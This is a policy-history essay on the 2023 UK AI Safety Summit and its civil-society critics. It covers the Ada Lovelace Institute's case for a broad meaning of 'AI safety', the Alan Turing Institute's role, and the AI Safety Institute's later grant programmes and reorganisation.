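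Some participants also attacked the idea, which Chatham House had supported, of an AI body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Zamaan Qureshi, an adviser to the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a group of Meta's critics, rejected such a commission because he thought it would let AI companies "grade their own homework". Sunak had used almost the same phrase to justify testing by a team of government scientists, but Qureshi wanted binding rules like the European Union's law on online platforms.

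All three organisers of the open letter were due to speak at the AI and Society Forum on 31 October at the Wellcome Collection in London. They publicised the forum in their announcements of the letter.

The AI Fringe was less hostile to the government. It was a series of events in London and across the country from 30 October to 3 November, meant to complement the summit and widen the discussion beyond frontier AI. Donelan spoke at the Fringe. Ada and Connected by Data helped to edit a collection of views afterwards with Responsible AI UK, the consultancy Milltown Partners, and Faculty, an AI company that had a place at the summit.

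In the civil society chapter of that collection, which Ada edited, the AI Fringe partners asked the government to expand AISI's focus because they thought "frontier AI" excluded many systems that public bodies were already introducing, including tools that advised people on pensions and tax. They also wanted new legislation and a place for the public in bodies such as AISI. The industry partners partly agreed. In their own chapter, they wrote that talk of exceptional future scenarios drew attention away from AI's effects on daily life, and that government should prioritise those effects while still preparing for existential risks.

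### The People's Panel

Connected by Data organised the People's Panel on AI to try to show how ordinary people could have taken part. Ada, the Mozilla Foundation and two Cambridge programmes supported it. Connected by Data's staff had the idea after hearing about citizens' juries and a scheme in Oregon in which a small group of voters examines a ballot proposal and reports to the other voters.

The Sortition Foundation, which recruits members of the public for such panels, chose the participants at random. According to JRF's *Let's give people power over AI*, a later account by the organisers, the foundation balanced the group by age, gender, ethnicity, familiarity with AI, home region and local level of deprivation. That account gives 11 members, while Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* gives 12. The members first met online, then spent four days in London. They attended sessions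 of the AI Fringe, questioned experts, tried out AI tools and watched the summit's livestream. An outside company, Hopkins Van Mil, ran their discussions.

On 3 November the panel presented its recommendations to government, industry, academia and civil society, including one for a British system of AI governance with "citizens at the heart of decision making". Panel members later spoke at a techUK conference, and three of them joined a session with people from 11 businesses. Connected by Data has since argued that future summits should include public panels. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society.

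The panel's dozen members cannot show what the whole country thinks, however carefully they were selected. The organisers also had a stake in the result, since Connected by Data exists to campaign for the kind of public voice that the panel recommended. They reduced this problem by using outside recruiters and facilitators and by publishing an independent evaluation. The panel is better evidence that the government could have involved the public if it had wanted to, since a small campaign group did so in the same week as the summit with far less money and staff than ministers had.

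### How far the critics opposed frontier safety

The signatories of the open letter called the agenda "overly focused" on existential risk, but they did not ask the government to cancel the summit, close the taskforce or stop testing models. They described their proposals as a foundation for managing future risks, which implies that they thought some of those risks deserved attention. In ODI's *A week in data and AI*, one signatory described the letter as a call to recognise present risks rather than focus "solely" on frontier AI. The civil society partners at the AI Fringe wanted to give AISI more to do.

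Some critics went further. Crider told Sunak to stop "rabbiting on about killer robots", and the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa said a "doomsday" summit was bound to fail because it ignored urgent harms. Lawrence had warned in his earlier letter against "simplistic narratives around existential threats". These critics thought fear of extinction was getting in the way of good policy, and more invitations would not have changed their minds.

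Mozilla and AI Now signed the letter even though they had places at Bletchley, which suggests that the objection to the agenda was genuine and not mainly resentment at being excluded. They may, however, have signed in support of groups without places. Others objected mainly to who held power. Adam Cantwell-Corn, in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, called the letter a challenge to the "unacceptable domination of AI policy by narrow interests". He wanted communities to have an equal seat at the table, a demand that would apply just as well to a summit on another AI topic, such as hiring software.

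Suspicion of corporate influence sometimes went beyond the evidence. Felipe Thomaz, who teaches marketing at Oxford, described the summit and a new American executive order as the result of a successful year-long lobbying campaign by the largest AI companies. He argued that governments had protected those companies from smaller rivals by requiring official approval before anyone could release a product. Britain had no such requirement. The companies clearly had good access to ministers, but the Bletchley summit created no new legal barrier to their competitors.

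Most critics opposed the government's priorities and the way it ran the summit, while a smaller group rejected the existential framing altogether. The critics disagreed about what ministers should do instead. Lawrence strongly supported the white paper's plan to rely on existing regulators, while The Citizens wanted governments to break up monopolies. The TUC and its partners avoided this disagreement in the letter by not asking for any particular law or regulator.

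## The Ada Lovelace Institute's case for a wider meaning of safety

The Ada Lovelace Institute had already asked for specific laws by the time the open letter appeared. Its report *Regulating AI in the UK*, published in July 2023, contains 18 recommendations to ministers. The institute wanted ministers to strengthen people's rights over automated decisions where existing law fell short, give regulators much more money, and make AI developers report on their models. It also wanted the Bletchley summit to adopt an "expansive" definition of AI safety.

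Ministers had set up a taskforce and called a summit in the name of "AI safety", but nobody had settled what the term meant. Its definition would largely decide which harms the taskforce and summit dealt with. In July, Ada proposed defining it as protecting people and society from the harms "that AI systems cause today". Read literally, that leaves out most of what worried the government. Two months later, in an essay for Ada, *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) asked for a definition covering the full range of harms from many types of AI system.

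### Four kinds of harm

Davies and Birtwistle sorted harms by how they come about:

- *Accidental harm* happens when a system fails or does something nobody expected, as when a self-driving car crashes.
- *Misuse* happens when someone uses a system maliciously, for example to produce misinformation.
- *Supply chain harm* happens while companies are making a system, if they treat workers badly, damage the environment or use personal data they should have left alone.
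- *Structural harm* happens when AI changes the economy, society or politics for the worse, for example by giving a few companies control of a market.

A hiring tool can cause all four kinds of harm. Suppose a software firm builds one on a general-purpose language model, and a supermarket chain uses it to read 20,000 applications and pick 500 people to interview. The model learned from text in which most managers are men, so it gives women lower scores for management jobs. This harm is accidental because neither the firm nor the supermarket wanted it. If a regional manager then tells the tool to reject anyone whose CV hints at union membership, the harm comes from misuse.

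The supply chain harm came earlier. The company that made the language model may have trained it on CVs copied from the web without permission, and may have paid people in a poorer country very little to label disturbing text. The structural harm comes later, if most large retailers buy tools built on the same model. If one recruiter dislikes an applicant, she can usually try another shop, but these retailers would all give her the same low score, even if none of them did anything wrong.

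The supermarket could discover the bias by comparing the tool's choices with those of its own recruiters, but it could not change the training data, which only the model's developer controls, or its competitors' choice of software.

British regulators might not catch these problems. Ada named recruitment, policing, education and the government's own handling of benefits among the fields that no regulator fully monitors. It also paid a law firm, AWO, to assess the protection people would have if ministers carried out their white paper and Parliament passed a data protection bill then before it. In one scenario, an employer used AI to manage shifts. AWO thought a regulator was unlikely to prevent the harm, and that workers would find it impractical to enforce their rights because they would have to go to court or a tribunal. In another, a lender used biometric data to judge mortgage applications.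 The customer could complain to a free ombudsman, and the financial regulator had strong powers to intervene. The sector accounted for most of the difference in protection, since neither case depended on how advanced the AI was.

The government's worries also fit Ada's scheme. An AI system escaping human control would be an extreme accident, and a terrorist using a chatbot to design a pathogen would be misuse. The gradual handover of decisions to AI that officials described in their discussion paper would be structural. Ada's definition therefore added subjects to the summit's agenda without removing any.

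### Why Ada thought the frontier was too narrow

The Ada Lovelace Institute began its argument with how Britain regulates other industries. Its briefing *Mission critical* (2023), published in the week of the summit, covered medicines, food, transport, energy, finance and communications. The medicines regulator checks whether a drug works as well as whether it does harm. The Civil Aviation Authority tries to prevent crashes, but it also deals with passengers' rights, security and the environmental effects of flying.

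For each of the four kinds of harm, Ada found an existing remedy:

| Kind of harm | Example from another industry | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | A drug that does not work or makes patients ill | The maker must supply evidence before it can sell the drug |
| Misuse | Money laundering through a bank | Banks must monitor transactions and report suspicious ones, or face heavy fines |
| Supply chain | Radiation at a nuclear site | Legal limits on workers' exposure |
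| Structural | Greenhouse gases from gas and electricity | Renewable energy and efficiency schemes |

Ada wanted these examples to show that governments had plenty of experience with complicated and uncertain technologies, so the novelty of AI was a poor excuse for waiting. It did not endorse the remedies or judge how well they worked. It also pointed out that all these regulators had legal powers, and that the state did not consider voluntary standards sufficient in any of these industries. *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024) returned to the comparison at much greater length a year later.

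The comparison supports a broad remit for regulators better than it supports a broad meaning of "safety". The aviation authority lists safety as one of its aims, alongside value for money and the environment. Davies and Birtwistle suggested that food safety includes whether food stays affordable, but few people would call food unsafe because it is expensive. If AI needs regulators with a remit as wide as the aviation authority's, it hardly matters whether ministers call that remit "safety". The word does matter for a two-day summit, because a meeting on air safety could reasonably leave out ticket prices.

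Ada also argued that the danger of an AI system depends on where people use it as well as on what it can do. A face-matching program accurate enough to sort holiday photographs can lead to a wrongful arrest if the police use it. Davies and Birtwistle wrote that systems far behind the frontier could do unexpected harm in a new setting, particularly if nobody had tested them there or consulted the people affected.

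This is clearly true of the hiring tool, and ministers had accepted something similar in their March white paper, which focused on uses of AI. It applies less well to weapons. A model without knowledge of chemistry cannot help a poisoner in any setting, so that risk depends first on capability. Davies and Birtwistle allowed for this by writing only that risk does not "simply" grow with capability.

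Ada also had its own reasons to care about the underlying models, because a flaw in a foundation model may pass into every product that other companies build on it. If 50 firms build hiring tools on one biased model, correcting the model is easier than finding and correcting 50 tools, some of whose makers may not know where the fault lies. Ada therefore wanted regulators to be able to look "upstream" at the model's developer, as well as at the employer using the tool.

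The Institute's objection to the word "frontier" was more technical. The government had tied its definition to "today's most advanced models", as Swali (2023) noted in *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK’s AI Safety Summit*. GPT-4 qualified in 2023, but would stop qualifying once developers released much better models, even though it could do as much damage as before. People also disagreed about what the word meant at the time. The trade publication Tech Monitor defined frontier models as larger or more powerful than any then available, which would have excluded GPT-4. Davies and Birtwistle had heard people in the industry claim that no model in use counted.

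Nicole Wheeler, a Birmingham researcher and Turing fellow who works on biological risks, had the same misgiving. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit*, she defended the summit's narrow scope because nobody could cover every safety issue in two days and these ones had been relatively neglected. But she regretted that ministers had moved from "foundation" models to "frontier" ones, fearing that governments might relax the restrictions on a capable model as soon as a noticeably better one appeared. Her support for the agenda makes her objection good evidence that Ada's complaint about the word was sound.

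A moving definition is much less of a problem for researchers than for lawmakers. A government team studying what the newest models can do should change which models it studies every few months, but companies need to know in advance which models a law covers. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that reporting duties cover "all powerful foundation models" available in Britain, whether or not they were at the frontier. That would keep GPT-4 in scope, but somebody would still have to define "powerful" and probably revise the definition as the technology improved.

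Finally, Davies and Birtwistle denied that ministers had to choose between kinds of risk. "This need not be a zero-sum game", they wrote, because testing before release, clear responsibility along the supply chain and public involvement would help with many different harms. Under Ada's July proposals for reporting, for example, developers would have to give officials access to their training data and internal audit results. A privacy regulator could search the data for personal records, and a security specialist could search it for material about pathogens. Researchers worried about loss of control could have at least as much reason as Ada to want another of its proposals, that developers notify the government when they began a very large training run so that officials had some warning of new capabilities.

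The argument works well for information and legal powers, since several regulators can use the same disclosure. It works less well for people and time, because an evaluator who is testing hiring tools for bias cannot spend the same hours on chemical weapons. Ada itself described parliamentary time as a scarce resource.

### What Ada welcomed

The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the taskforce's £100 million in July and called the commitment to drive AI safety forward internationally "admirable". It did not ask the government to spend less on frontier AI. Davies and Birtwistle were glad of public investment in understanding the most advanced systems, because companies kept so much of their research secret and the public needed independent alternatives. They also welcomed the companies' voluntary promises, provided governments soon turned them into legal duties with strong penalties.

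Ada proposed that the taskforce work on a public register of AI harms and failures, tests for the damage that foundation models might do in actual use, and regular monitoring of developers' use of computing power. It was also open to public funding for building AI, provided the money went to things the market neglected, such as data tools for local councils. It doubted that a British rival to GPT-4 would be worth the cost.

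Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at Ada, combined this welcome with impatience in his statement for the summit. He argued that if AI was going to transform the economy, as ministers said, people should expect the state to govern it as it governs other things of similar importance. He was careful not to endorse the premise, and warned against accepting hype from industry or government. This was slightly awkward for ministers, who could not easily defend light regulation by saying that AI mattered less than they had claimed.

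They could still reply, as Sunak did, that rules should wait until people understood the technology. Birtwistle answered that "we do not need better evidence to justify the regulation of AI." Like Mittelstadt, he pointed to a decade of research into AI's effects and how to manage them. But most of that research must have concerned older systems, and Birtwistle conceded that nobody fully understood what some newer models could do, so Sunak still had a case for caution in regulating those. In the meantime, Birtwistle wanted companies to make detailed public commitments on all AI harms, and governments to publish a timetable for replacing these "sticking plasters" with law. Ada pushed harder for this from 2024, when it also became more critical of model testing.

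### Choosing what to do first

The main weakness of Ada's definition is that it gives a small institute very little help in deciding what to work on. Training a model on a novelist's books without permission, a biased hiring tool and an engineered plague all count as safety problems. The four categories describe how each harm comes about, but not how bad it is, how likely it is or whether anyone can do much about it, which a team needs to know to plan next month's work.

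Ada responded in part that one small team should not have to do the whole job. Its October briefing compared the taskforce with established regulators. In 2022 the Civil Aviation Authority had about £140 million a year and 1,270 staff, and the medicines regulator about £120 million and 1,177 staff. The taskforce had a single payment of £100 million for 18 months, or roughly £67 million a year. That was almost twice the £36 million of the Office of Rail and Road, so it was not small by British standards. Ada's stronger point was that the money was temporary and funded none of the ordinary regulators' work on AI. Still, more money would only postpone the question, because a large regulator also has to set priorities.

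Davies and Birtwistle suggested asking the people affected. They wrote that the importance of a harm depends on one's point of view, so policymakers should ask "safety for whom, and from what?" Fake pornographic images mostly hurt women, and bad working conditions in the AI supply chain mostly hurt low-paid workers in poorer countries. A committee of officials and executives could easily overlook both. Consulting more people would correct that but would also produce a longer list of urgent problems. A warehouse worker and a counter-terrorism officer will probably give different answers, and the institute offered no rule for deciding between them.

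Ada's writing on evidence implies a more useful rule, which is that the state should legislate where the evidence is good and do research where it is poor. Ada welcomed spending on research into AI's risks, but did not want this to delay action on harms that people already understood well. Under this rule, hiring software would need enforcement more than another study, while the new testing body would spend much of its time on frontier models, because that is where least is known. The institute that ministers set up is quite close to this, but the government lacked the legislation that the rule also called for.

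Ada did not draw that conclusion. It wanted the taskforce and the summit themselves to use the broad definition, but never explained how the taskforce should divide its time. It conceded that the summit could not "address every angle" of AI governance, but insisted that a conversation limited to technical fixes for misuse and loss of control was inadequate. That position is reasonable for a summit agenda, where adding a session is easy, but harder to apply to a laboratory.

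### The communique from inside the summit

On 1 November, the summit's first day, some of the civil society participants published a joint communique that repeated much of Ada's case. They wanted governments to enforce the laws that already applied to AI, then add new ones that required independent testing at every stage, made clear who was liable when things went wrong, and let regulators impose sanctions.

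The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) sets out three priorities for international work and for any new institutes that came out of the summit. First, safety research must extend beyond the laboratory to the places where people use AI, and researchers should be willing to ask whether a task needs AI at all. Second, research meant to guide policy must be clearly independent of industry, with regulators and researchers setting the terms on which evaluators get access to models and data. Third, governments should not wait for more research before taking measures already available to them, such as compulsory transparency and testing.

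The participants went further than Sunak on independence. He had objected to companies "marking their own homework", and they wrote that companies should not be allowed to "assign" it either. A developer has a great deal of influence over the result of an evaluation if it decides which model the evaluator sees, for how long and to answer which questions, even if a civil servant writes the report. AISI, which launched the next day, had no legal right to set those terms.

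The 12 signatories were seven organisations and five individuals. The organisations included Ada, AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group. The individuals included Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study and Deborah Raji, a researcher on AI audits. All were based in Britain or the United States, which seems slightly at odds with their call for more voices from outside the rich countries, though they admitted that they could not speak for everyone affected. Most of the civil society and academic bodies at Bletchley did not sign, including the Alan Turing Institute, which took part in the talks according to ADS's *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration*.

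The list also includes the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that works to make the world more resilient to extreme risks. It was much closer to the government than AI Now was. CLTR's *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events* praised the summit's "real, meaningful progress" and mentioned that the think tank had contributed to the official guide to safety practices. Jess Whittlestone, its head of AI policy, was at Bletchley on the first day and had begun spending one day a week in the technology department, advising on regulation. On the second day, Amba Kak of AI Now warned ministers and executives about a different problem, the growing power of a handful of companies over the economy (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, 2023).

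CLTR could sign the communique partly because its wording didn't require a group worried about catastrophe to give anything up. The signatories asked governments to regulate "the full range of risks", including current ones, and presented action on today's problems as groundwork for dealing with later ones. In its introduction, Ada went further and said the signatories wanted regulation of well-established harms "instead of narrowly focusing on 'frontier' models".

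It also fitted what CLTR already believed. In August, CLTR had published a paper on AI risk with the Turing's security research centre (Janjeva and Mulani, 2023). The risks in that paper included accidents caused by irresponsible deployment, according to a law firm's summary, CMS Law-Now's *A roadmap to a resilient AI ecosystem* (2023). After the summit, CLTR called for studies of how AI systems behave in society and for regulation with clear requirements for developers. It found "more agreement than disagreement" at the AI Fringe, where speakers thought both frontier risks and those from less advanced systems were important.

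The claim that the choice need not be zero-sum therefore has some merit. An organisation devoted to extreme risks and one devoted to corporate power both wanted independent testers, legal duties and regulators who could punish companies. They most clearly shared a distrust of self-regulation. The communique is weaker evidence of agreement about priorities. It puts enforcement of existing law first, but it does not set out how a testing institute should divide its staff between biased software and biological weapons, and trying to settle that might have split the alliance. CLTR was also only one group. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which also had places at Bletchley, did not sign.

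### Praise with reservations

Britain's four national academies, for engineering, science, medicine, and the humanities and social sciences, took a gentler line after the summit. In a joint statement published by the Royal Academy of Engineering, they welcomed the summit's progress, and called for action on both AI's immediate effects on lives and jobs and longer-term concerns about existential risk. They wanted every discipline to take part and the public to be involved from the start.

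The academies gave a different reason from Ada's for dealing with near-term risks. They worried that these could "erode trust" and discourage people from adopting useful technology, an argument that a minister keen on growth could readily accept. They did not ask for a law or object to who was invited to the summit. The British Academy had used its official pre-summit event for a private roundtable on AI for the public good, and then joined the AI Fringe with a public debate on AI and work. The academies' statement shows how far the wider view of safety had spread among established institutions, but a government could agree with all of it without changing its policy.

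*After the Summit* (Hawes and Hall, 2023), a University of Southampton paper published that December, was more specific. Ben Hawes was a technology policy consultant. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, had co-written an independent review of AI for the British government in 2017 and had just joined the United Nations' new advisory body on AI. They judged the summit more of a success than many had expected. The organisers had arranged it quickly and brought in China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria as well as the usual Western democracies.

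They also said the summit concentrated on long-term risks and gave too little room to known harms, which for many people "are what's the matter with AI". They quoted Ada on this point, and thought it reasonable to suspect that large technology companies had influenced the choice. Governments had at least acknowledged the omission in the Bletchley Declaration, which affirms that addressing bias, privacy and human rights is necessary and urgent. Jack Stilgoe, a University College London professor who had criticised the focus on existential risk, was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of risks in the declaration, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*.

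Hawes and Hall gave the organisers more credit than the Ada Lovelace Institute did. Like Donelan, they saw a gap in international work on long-term risks, and they thought it was not obvious that the summit had held back work on nearer-term risks. They found it harder to answer the complaint that human-rights and campaign groups were missing. They wanted those groups to have real influence over future decisions, and proposed that governments work out together which interests currently had no influence.

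They also expected research on long-term risks to improve understanding of "the full spectrum of risks". The signatories of the open letter and the communique had argued the reverse, that dealing with present harms would prepare governments for future ones. A team that learns to test a frontier model may well find flaws that also affect hiring tools, but somebody has to pass its findings to a regulator with the power and staff to act on them.

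## How the Alan Turing Institute and individual researchers joined the work

While the Ada Lovelace Institute argued over the meaning of safety, the Alan Turing Institute helped the government with practical arrangements. In September 2023 the government named it one of four hosts for official discussions before the summit, according to UKTN's *UK unveils AI events ahead of safety summit* (2023).

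In its digest of the official events, the UK government recorded support for the AI Standards Hub, which the Turing was already running with two partners, and a suggestion that social scientists could help to reduce bias. Officials wrote that AISI would explore the risks people had raised, including bias and disinformation. They did not say who made each comment, so the digest does not show how much the Turing's own event contributed.

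In the UK government's press release for AISI's launch on 2 November, Jean Innes cited Britain's record on "AI safety, ethics and standards" and offered the Turing's expertise in work it was already doing.

AISI's remit was wide enough to make use of the Turing's work. In AISI's founding paper, the UK government defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI. These harms could be physical, psychological, social or economic, and could affect one person or the whole world. This is close to the definition Ada had asked for. AISI could also examine a system built for a single task if it had high potential for harm. Ministers wanted AISI's tests of societal impact to build on the work of Ada and the Turing. These tests might take place partly after a model's release and draw on reports of incidents. But the paper set out no budget or joint programme for the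 Turing, so the Turing's influence would depend on what it and AISI went on to do.

### Security research

The partnership is easiest to trace in security. In November 2024 the cabinet minister Pat McFadden announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO conference on cyber defence. The government's Integrated Security Fund provided £8.2 million, according to LASR (2024). The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* describes a leading role for Oxford in collaboration with the Turing. Markson (2024), in *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*, lists the Turing and AISI as partners, along with GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre and several government departments and agencies.

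The laboratory works on risks "to and from AI", in the words of the Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*. Risks to AI include an attacker corrupting the training data of a bank's fraud detector, while risks from AI include an attacker using a language model to write malicious software. AISI's tests of hacking ability deal mainly with risks from AI.

The Turing and AISI were both part of LASR, but this is weak evidence that the turn to frontier safety changed the Turing. The institute had worked with GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence before AISI existed, and LASR extended that role.

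A smaller project came closer to the concerns of the summit's critics. According to *Strengthening AI resilience*, from the AI Security Institute, Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell of the Turing won a grant from the institute to study AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents and the public disorder it might cause. (Janjeva had co-written the 2023 paper on AI risk with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.) After a bombing, for example, someone might circulate a convincing fake video that names the wrong suspect, and a crowd might gather outside his house before the police could correct it. This is a present harm as well as a security problem, and making such a video does not require the newest model.

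### What Turing researchers said for themselves

The Turing's chief executive welcomed AISI without criticising the government, but researchers connected with the institute were less restrained. Anthony Cohn, a Leeds professor who led the Turing's work on foundation models, responded to Sunak's speech of 26 October 2023 in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*. He thought existential risks were "certainly not imminent" but wanted governments to start negotiating rules at once, because a global agreement would be hard to reach and because deepfakes could affect elections the following year. He welcomed attention to such nearer-term risks, "particularly from frontier AI systems".

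Cohn also welcomed the plan for a safety institute that would publish its evaluations. But he disagreed with Sunak that regulation had to wait until people fully understood the technology, and noted that the European Union was taking the matter much more seriously. In the meantime he wanted guidelines, even unenforceable ones, to show companies what rules to expect. He also asked for research into how to certify AI systems. A week later, AISI's founders ruled that out as part of their institute's work.

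Nicole Wheeler, the Turing fellow who works on biological risks, was harsher about the speech, although she thought the risks in the government's discussion paper were "not over-hyped". She told the Science Media Centre that Britain could not be both the most pro-industry regulator in the world and a leader in safety. She wanted companies to get an outside evaluation before they could be approved to release a model. She also objected to Sunak's choice of benefit fraud as an example of AI for social good. She said an algorithm in Michigan had falsely accused more than 30,000 people of fraud in two years, and one in Australia had accused around 400,000.

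She argued from these cases that governments were already late in dealing with concrete harms and should avoid being late again with existential ones. This is one of the better answers to the claim that concern about one kind of harm must come at the expense of the other.

Wheeler also thought that models built for specific tasks in biology were more dangerous at the time than frontier models, though she expected this to change. If she was right, even a team concerned only with bioterrorism would have missed some of the most dangerous tools by testing only the largest chatbots. AISI's founders had given it a remit that allowed it to cover such tools.

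The Turing's ethics researchers worked on other harms. David Leslie, the institute's director of ethics and responsible innovation research, was also a professor at Queen Mary University of London. On 2 November, the day Sunak launched AISI, he held an event there, with the Turing as a partner, on children's rights and fairness in the use of data. He said people had paid too little attention to how AI systems affect children, and called this "a ticking timebomb", according to *Professor David Leslie Leads AI Fringe Event* (Queen Mary University of London, 2023). The event also launched eight workbooks to update the official guidance on AI ethics in the public sector.

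On the same day, the Alan Turing Institute endorsed the government's new testing body and helped launch guidance for officials whose AI systems might be far less advanced than frontier models. It could do both kinds of work because nobody had yet required it to choose between them.

Leslie later went much further in *‘Frontier AI,’ Power, and the Public Interest*, whose 17 co-authors included Ashurst and Shannon Vallor. They asked who set the agenda for frontier AI and who controlled the means of producing it. They wanted the world to treat AI as a "global public utility" under democratic control, with communities helping to set the agenda.

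This is a more radical demand than any of Ada's 18 recommendations. AISI examines models that companies have already decided to build, and even a regulator with the power to block a release would leave the decision to build with the companies. Leslie and his co-authors wanted public control that would give citizens a say in what gets built. They asked good questions about power, but the British government could not have carried out their proposal alone, since most leading developers were American. The Turing's work with the government did not stop one of its directors from publishing this argument.

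### People who moved into the new bodies

Some researchers went to work for the government. On 30 October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce announced that Rumman Chowdhury would help develop its safety infrastructure and its evaluations of AI's effects on society. She ran Humane Intelligence, had led Twitter's team on the ethics of machine learning, and had organised a large public event that year at which people tried to make chatbots misbehave. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, had already agreed to join on secondment to design social evaluations for frontier models, according to the Taskforce's September report.

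These appointments brought present harms into the testing programme. Societal harm was one of four subjects the taskforce chose for its demonstrations on the summit's first day, along with misuse, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. But the three researchers were to study only the social effects of frontier models, so their work would not have covered, for example, a benefits department's fraud-scoring software.

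None of the three came from Ada or the Turing. Jade Leung, whose appointment was announced alongside Chowdhury's, came from OpenAI, where she had worked on the governance of very advanced AI. According to AISI, she was its chief technology officer within seven months. Her promotion is consistent with the organisation's main interest in frontier risks, though a single promotion is weak evidence.

Andrew Strait is the person most often linked with a move from Ada to AISI. His biography in the MIT Sloan Management Review ends with his time at Ada, where he was an associate director responsible for work on emerging technologies and industry practices, so it doesn't confirm the date of any move or what he did afterwards. It does show that he worked in industry before Ada, as an ethics and policy researcher at Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose models AISI tests.

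While at Ada, Strait strongly disagreed that organisations were doing enough to manage AI risks. He argued that auditing tools rarely led to action after an audit, and that without regulation companies would treat risk management as a "nice-to-have" cost. AISI had the same problem, because it could report a flaw in a model but could not order the developer to fix it.

### The grants for systemic safety

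The clearest success at AISI for the kind of research that Ada and the Turing do was a programme of grants for *systemic AI safety*. The AI Safety Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* describes this as research into the risks that deploying AI poses to society, beyond the capabilities of individual models. Suppose a hospital buys a language model to summarise patients' notes. The model may do well in a laboratory test, yet doctors who trust it may stop reading the full notes and miss an allergy that it left out. If most hospitals buy the same product, they may all make the same mistake. A researcher can find these problems only by studying the hospitals as well as the model.

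AISI announced the programme at the 2024 Seoul summit and opened it with £4 million, due to rise to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in the government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* that he wanted to speed up AI adoption and that this required public trust. Ministers therefore had a reason to fund the research even if they disagreed with the summit's critics.

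The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that more than 300 applicants sought the funding. EPSRC and the innovation agency Innovate UK ran the assessment. More than 150 outside reviewers produced a shortlist of 82, which an expert panel scored, and AISI then chose 20 projects. Each could receive up to £200,000 for about a year's work, so the maximum total was £4 million, or 4% of the taskforce's initial funding.

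Many of the projects dealt with workplaces and public services:

- Haris Shuaib of Newton's Tree, a company, studied the use and oversight of language models in clinical care.
- Researchers at Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin worked on the safe use of AI in the public sector.
- A team led by the Health and Safety Executive's research centre examined AI in high-hazard industries.
- Carl Macrae of Nottingham designed ways to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them.
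- A group at Ulster University looked at AI in judicial decisions.

Other projects were more technical. Six of the 20 project titles mention agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Adel Bibi and his Oxford colleagues, for instance, wanted to evaluate and certify agents that send emails or make bank payments, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*.

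Two of the grants went to people who had criticised the government's agenda. In October 2023 Gina Neff, then at Cambridge, had complained that the summit would ignore most people's concerns, including digital skills and "how we work with powerful AI tools". AISI later paid for her project at Queen Mary on the skills that workplaces need to counter the risks of AI. Jack Stilgoe, who had objected to the focus on existential risk, joined a project on models that can work out where someone took a photograph, an ability that could help a stalker find a victim. The government had given no union a place at Bletchley, but AISI's list of subjects also includes training on AI risks for union workers.

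Neff's grant matches her complaint strikingly well, but that does not prove her criticism caused the programme. AISI's founders had promised work on societal impacts from the start, and Kyle had his own economic reasons. The grants do show that someone could attack the summit publicly and still receive money from the institution it produced.

The programme's later history is less clear. AISI expected the first projects to produce results within 12 months, but it is uncertain whether it ever spent the rest of the planned £8.5 million on a second group. By the time of the awards it had changed its name to the AI Security Institute, and its next scheme, the Challenge Fund, supported research on security. When it explained the new fund, the institute still mentioned the risk of "systemic disruptions" in hospitals, financial markets and energy grids, but alongside misuse and attacks on AI systems.

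AISI funded alignment research through a much larger scheme. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reported that it awarded £27 million in March 2026 to 60 projects in eight countries. The average was £450,000 per project, more than twice the maximum for a systemic safety project. This comparison exaggerates the difference in British public spending, because other governments, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also backed the scheme. OpenAI alone gave about £5.6 million. The companies' funding raises another problem, because the civil society groups at Bletchley had asked for policy research to be clearly independent of industry.

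### The Turing turns to defence

The Turing was in difficulty before ministers asked it to change direction. In April 2024 independent reviewers found clear value in its work but criticised how it was run, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). They also called for a stronger funding settlement.

In his letter of July 2025, Kyle went beyond the institute's management and told it what to study, proposing that it turn towards national security and defence. A Turing employee who had consulted colleagues told Packer, in *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, that a single focus was "too narrow". The employee argued that AI is valuable because people can apply it to so many fields, and that a national institute should work on that scale. Kyle's department replied that the Turing was independent but relied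 heavily on public money, so it was fair for government to have "some kind of input" on its future.

Ministers had threatened to review the Turing's £100 million of public funding if the institute did not change, according to JawaPos' *Institut AI Unggulan Inggris Didesak Reformasi Strategis Usai Dinilai Kurang Efektif* (2026), an Indonesian account of a Guardian report. The threat went well beyond the say that most people would allow a government over public money. After a whistleblower complained, the Charity Commission reminded the institute's trustees of their legal duties.

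Innes announced on 4 September 2025 that she would step down, calling it the "right time for new leadership", according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025). The board wanted her successor to deepen the institute's ties with defence and security partners and to bring in more expertise on those subjects, including at board level, according to Electronic Specifier's *CEO of Alan Turing Institute steps down amid strategic shift*. The chair, Doug Gurr, also left in April 2026 to become permanent chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, JawaPos reported.

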